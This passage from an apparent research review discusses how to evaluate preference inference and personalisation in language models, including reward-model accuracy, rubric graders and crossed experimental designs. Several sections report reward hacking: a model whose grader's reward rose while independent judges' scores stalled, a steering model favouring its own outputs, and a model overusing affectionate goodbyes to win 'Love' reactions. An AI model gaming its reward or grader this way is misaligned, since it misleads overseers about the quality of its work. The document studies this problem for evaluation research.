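Nobody seems to have trained a model on CUPID's inference score, but there is evidence from training on similar checklists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the share of listed criteria, weighted by importance, that a grader model judged each response to meet. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grader's decisions.

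GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when it graded the model before training. When it was the grader during training, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly accepted, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. PrefMatcher-7B's agreement with GPT-4o was likewise measured on models that had not been trained with PrefMatcher-7B as the grader, so that agreement might not hold after such training.

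A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer mistakes, and its error rate didn't rise during training. But the checklist was still incomplete. Judges who used it preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its responses were less accurate, relevant and concise.

### Accurate reward models and poor responses

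Personalised training often relies on a reward model, which learns from people's past choices to score new responses. Its accuracy, used here as a proxy for the ability to infer preferences, is the share of response pairs in which it scores the user's preferred response higher.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate reward models lead to better writing. They used academics' abstracts and the titles that the same academics had written, so they could compare each generated title with a real one. The reward model steered the writing model one token at a time. Each candidate token received

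score = log P(token) + λ × reward

where P is the writing model's probability and λ sets the strength of the steering. The table shows the results with a 7B writing model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Reward model prefers its own steered title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 | – |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
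| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| GenARM (one model for all users) | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The first two reward models differed by almost 20 points in accuracy but led to equally good titles. The alternative version of LoRe was as accurate as the best reward model, but its titles were worse on average than those written without steering. However, its results varied widely between training runs. Across all the methods, accuracy had a slightly negative rank correlation with ROUGE-1 at every model size.

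The last column shows the danger of using the same model to steer and to judge. GenARM's reward model scored the titles it had steered higher almost every time, but those titles were no closer to the real ones. Showing the writing model some of the user's past examples worked best. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good title may share few words with the original, but no reward model can influence it.

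Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor one to train with. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. A reward model that gives good responses 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 is always right, but the training signal is tiny. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

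(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

so rewards with a thousandth of the variance raise this minimum time tenfold. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can therefore produce better responses in the same training time. The variance also depends on which responses the writing model tends to produce, so the best reward model for one writer may be a bad choice for another.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, are more optimistic, describing accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will perform in use. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 when reward models picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when they were used to train the writing model. Both figures are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but they are still low and come from only six reward models. An approximate 95%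 interval for the higher figure runs from −0.63 to 0.91. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs. That makes the six accuracies precise, but it doesn't show that the correlation would hold for other reward models.

Inferring user preferences can still be useful in training if the reward also depends on the response. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a 4B model trained with rewards for fitting the user's persona scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on open-ended ones, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat.

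Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward inference directly, but as an addition to the usual reward at the end of a conversation. After each turn, the model can earn a bonus for improving its estimate of what kind of user it is talking to:

bonus = γ × φ(new estimate) − φ(old estimate)

Here φ measures how good the estimate is, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. In the discounted sum of bonuses over a long conversation, the φ terms from consecutive turns cancel, leaving only the value for the initial estimate, which the model can't change. The bonus therefore doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. It helps the model learn faster without making inference the goal. With simulated users, this training improved both what the model learned about them and how well it adapted.

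### Testing both abilities on the same preference

A better evaluation would test inference and satisfaction on the same preference and report how often a model passes both tests, only one or neither. Feng and colleagues did this for recall and behaviour. They note that an earlier benchmark, PersonaMem, had both kinds of test but used different preferences for each, so it couldn't show whether a model failed to use a preference it could recall. CUPID already includes both tasks for the same 756 cases, so anyone with the individual scores could match them case by case without rerunning any models.

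The generation test also needs a baseline score for responses written without any history. CUPID has a ceiling, the oracle preference setting, but no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the average score of 6.27 a model could get by writing a generic response. Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark so that generic responses score zero on average, but for most benchmarks it would be enough to run the same requests without the history.

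Some test cases should include preferences that the response should not apply, such as a taste for jokes when the user requests a legal letter. Evaluators should score these cases separately, because a single average would let a model offset such errors by applying more of the suitable preferences elsewhere.

Different judges should grade the two tests, so that one judge's bias towards a model doesn't raise both of that model's scores. A second judge can also check the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades every response with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another model family, then reports the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Feng and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 judgements and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for recall and 0.88 for behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement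 expected by chance.

Two judges can make the same mistakes, so some real users should rate responses to their own requests. This matters most for individual responses, on which judges and users often disagree. A few hundred ratings would show whether the judge is biased towards one system, though they wouldn't replace the judge.

### Separating inference from writing

Even a paired test compares models that differ in both inference and writing. A crossed experiment can separate the two. Each model first states the user's preference for every case. Each model then writes responses from every model's stated preferences, including its own, without seeing the conversations. Here are invented average scores for two models, with two extra columns for comparison:

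| | No preference | Preference inferred by A | Preference inferred by B | True preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response written by A | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Response written by B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

If each model used only its own inferences, A would score 6 and B would score 7, so B would seem better at personalisation. The full table shows that A is better at inference, since responses score one point higher with the preferences A infers than with B's, whichever model writes them. B is better at writing, scoring two points higher than A when both receive the same preferences. The best system would have A infer the preferences and B write the responses.

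With more models, an analyst could describe each cell as

score(i, j) = overall average + inference(i) + writing(j) + match(i, j)

where model i infers the preference and model j writes the response. The match term is zero throughout the invented table. It would be large if some models' descriptions helped only certain writers, as happened in POPI when a summariser and a writer trained together. In that case, no single number could describe how good a model's inferences are.

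The crossed experiment also gives a much better test of whether more accurate inference leads to better responses. For each case, the same writer receives ten different statements of the same preference, each with its own F1 score. If the more accurate statements lead to better responses, neither the writer's ability nor the difficulty of the case can explain the difference. The statements would still differ in wording, but CUPID's 30-word limit keeps their lengths similar.

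The crossed experiment can't measure whether a model would use a preference without having it placed in the prompt. To measure that, the researcher also needs each model's score with the full history, to compare with the score it gets from its own stated preference.

Crossing all ten models with each other on all 756 cases would take 75,600 responses, ten times as many as CUPID's generation task. Using a random sample of 100 cases would take 10,000, only about a third more than that task.

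### More cases or more models?

Another way to strengthen CUPID's evidence would be to test more models, but it would take a lot of them. Suppose the aim is a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.1 around a correlation of 0.76. On the Fisher scale, the interval extends 1.96/√(n − 3) in each direction. Near a correlation r, a small step on that scale changes the correlation by about 1 − r² times as much. So the number of models, n, must satisfy

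(1 − 0.76²) × 1.96 / √(n − 3) = 0.1

which gives n ≈ 71. With 70 models, the exact interval would run from 0.64 to 0.84.

The 70 models would have to be independent, and there may not be that many. Even with 70, general capability could explain the correlation.

Individual cases are far easier to collect than model averages. If one model inferred half of 756 preferences correctly, and satisfied 60% of those and 40% of the rest, its use rate would exceed its unaided satisfaction rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 27. The true interval would be a little wider because each CUPID user supplies three cases. A single model can therefore provide a fairly precise estimate of how inference and satisfaction are related across cases, which model averages cannot give, however many there are. Some of the difference could come from preferences that are easy both to infer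 and to satisfy, and the crossed experiment would rule this out.

### What a satisfaction score leaves out

A response can satisfy a preference and still be wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the PERG benchmark to measure this. PERG adds a relevant preference, such as a liking for concise explanations, to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The breakage rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. It was 5% for GPT-4.1 and 26% for Mistral 7B.

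One cause is that a preference for brevity can cut short the reasoning a model needs to reach the right answer. Okite and colleagues therefore had one agent answer the question without seeing the preference and another adapt the answer to the user. For Llama 3 70B, this reduced the share of responses that were wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5%. CUPID's judge uses only the checklist, so it would not detect such errors.

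Users may also reward a response for being pleasant when it isn't useful. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to write messages that were predicted to get a "Love" reaction from real users. The model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which had often earned that reaction before. When this reward had a large weight, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and repeated goodbyes appeared. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0% without the repeated goodbyes.
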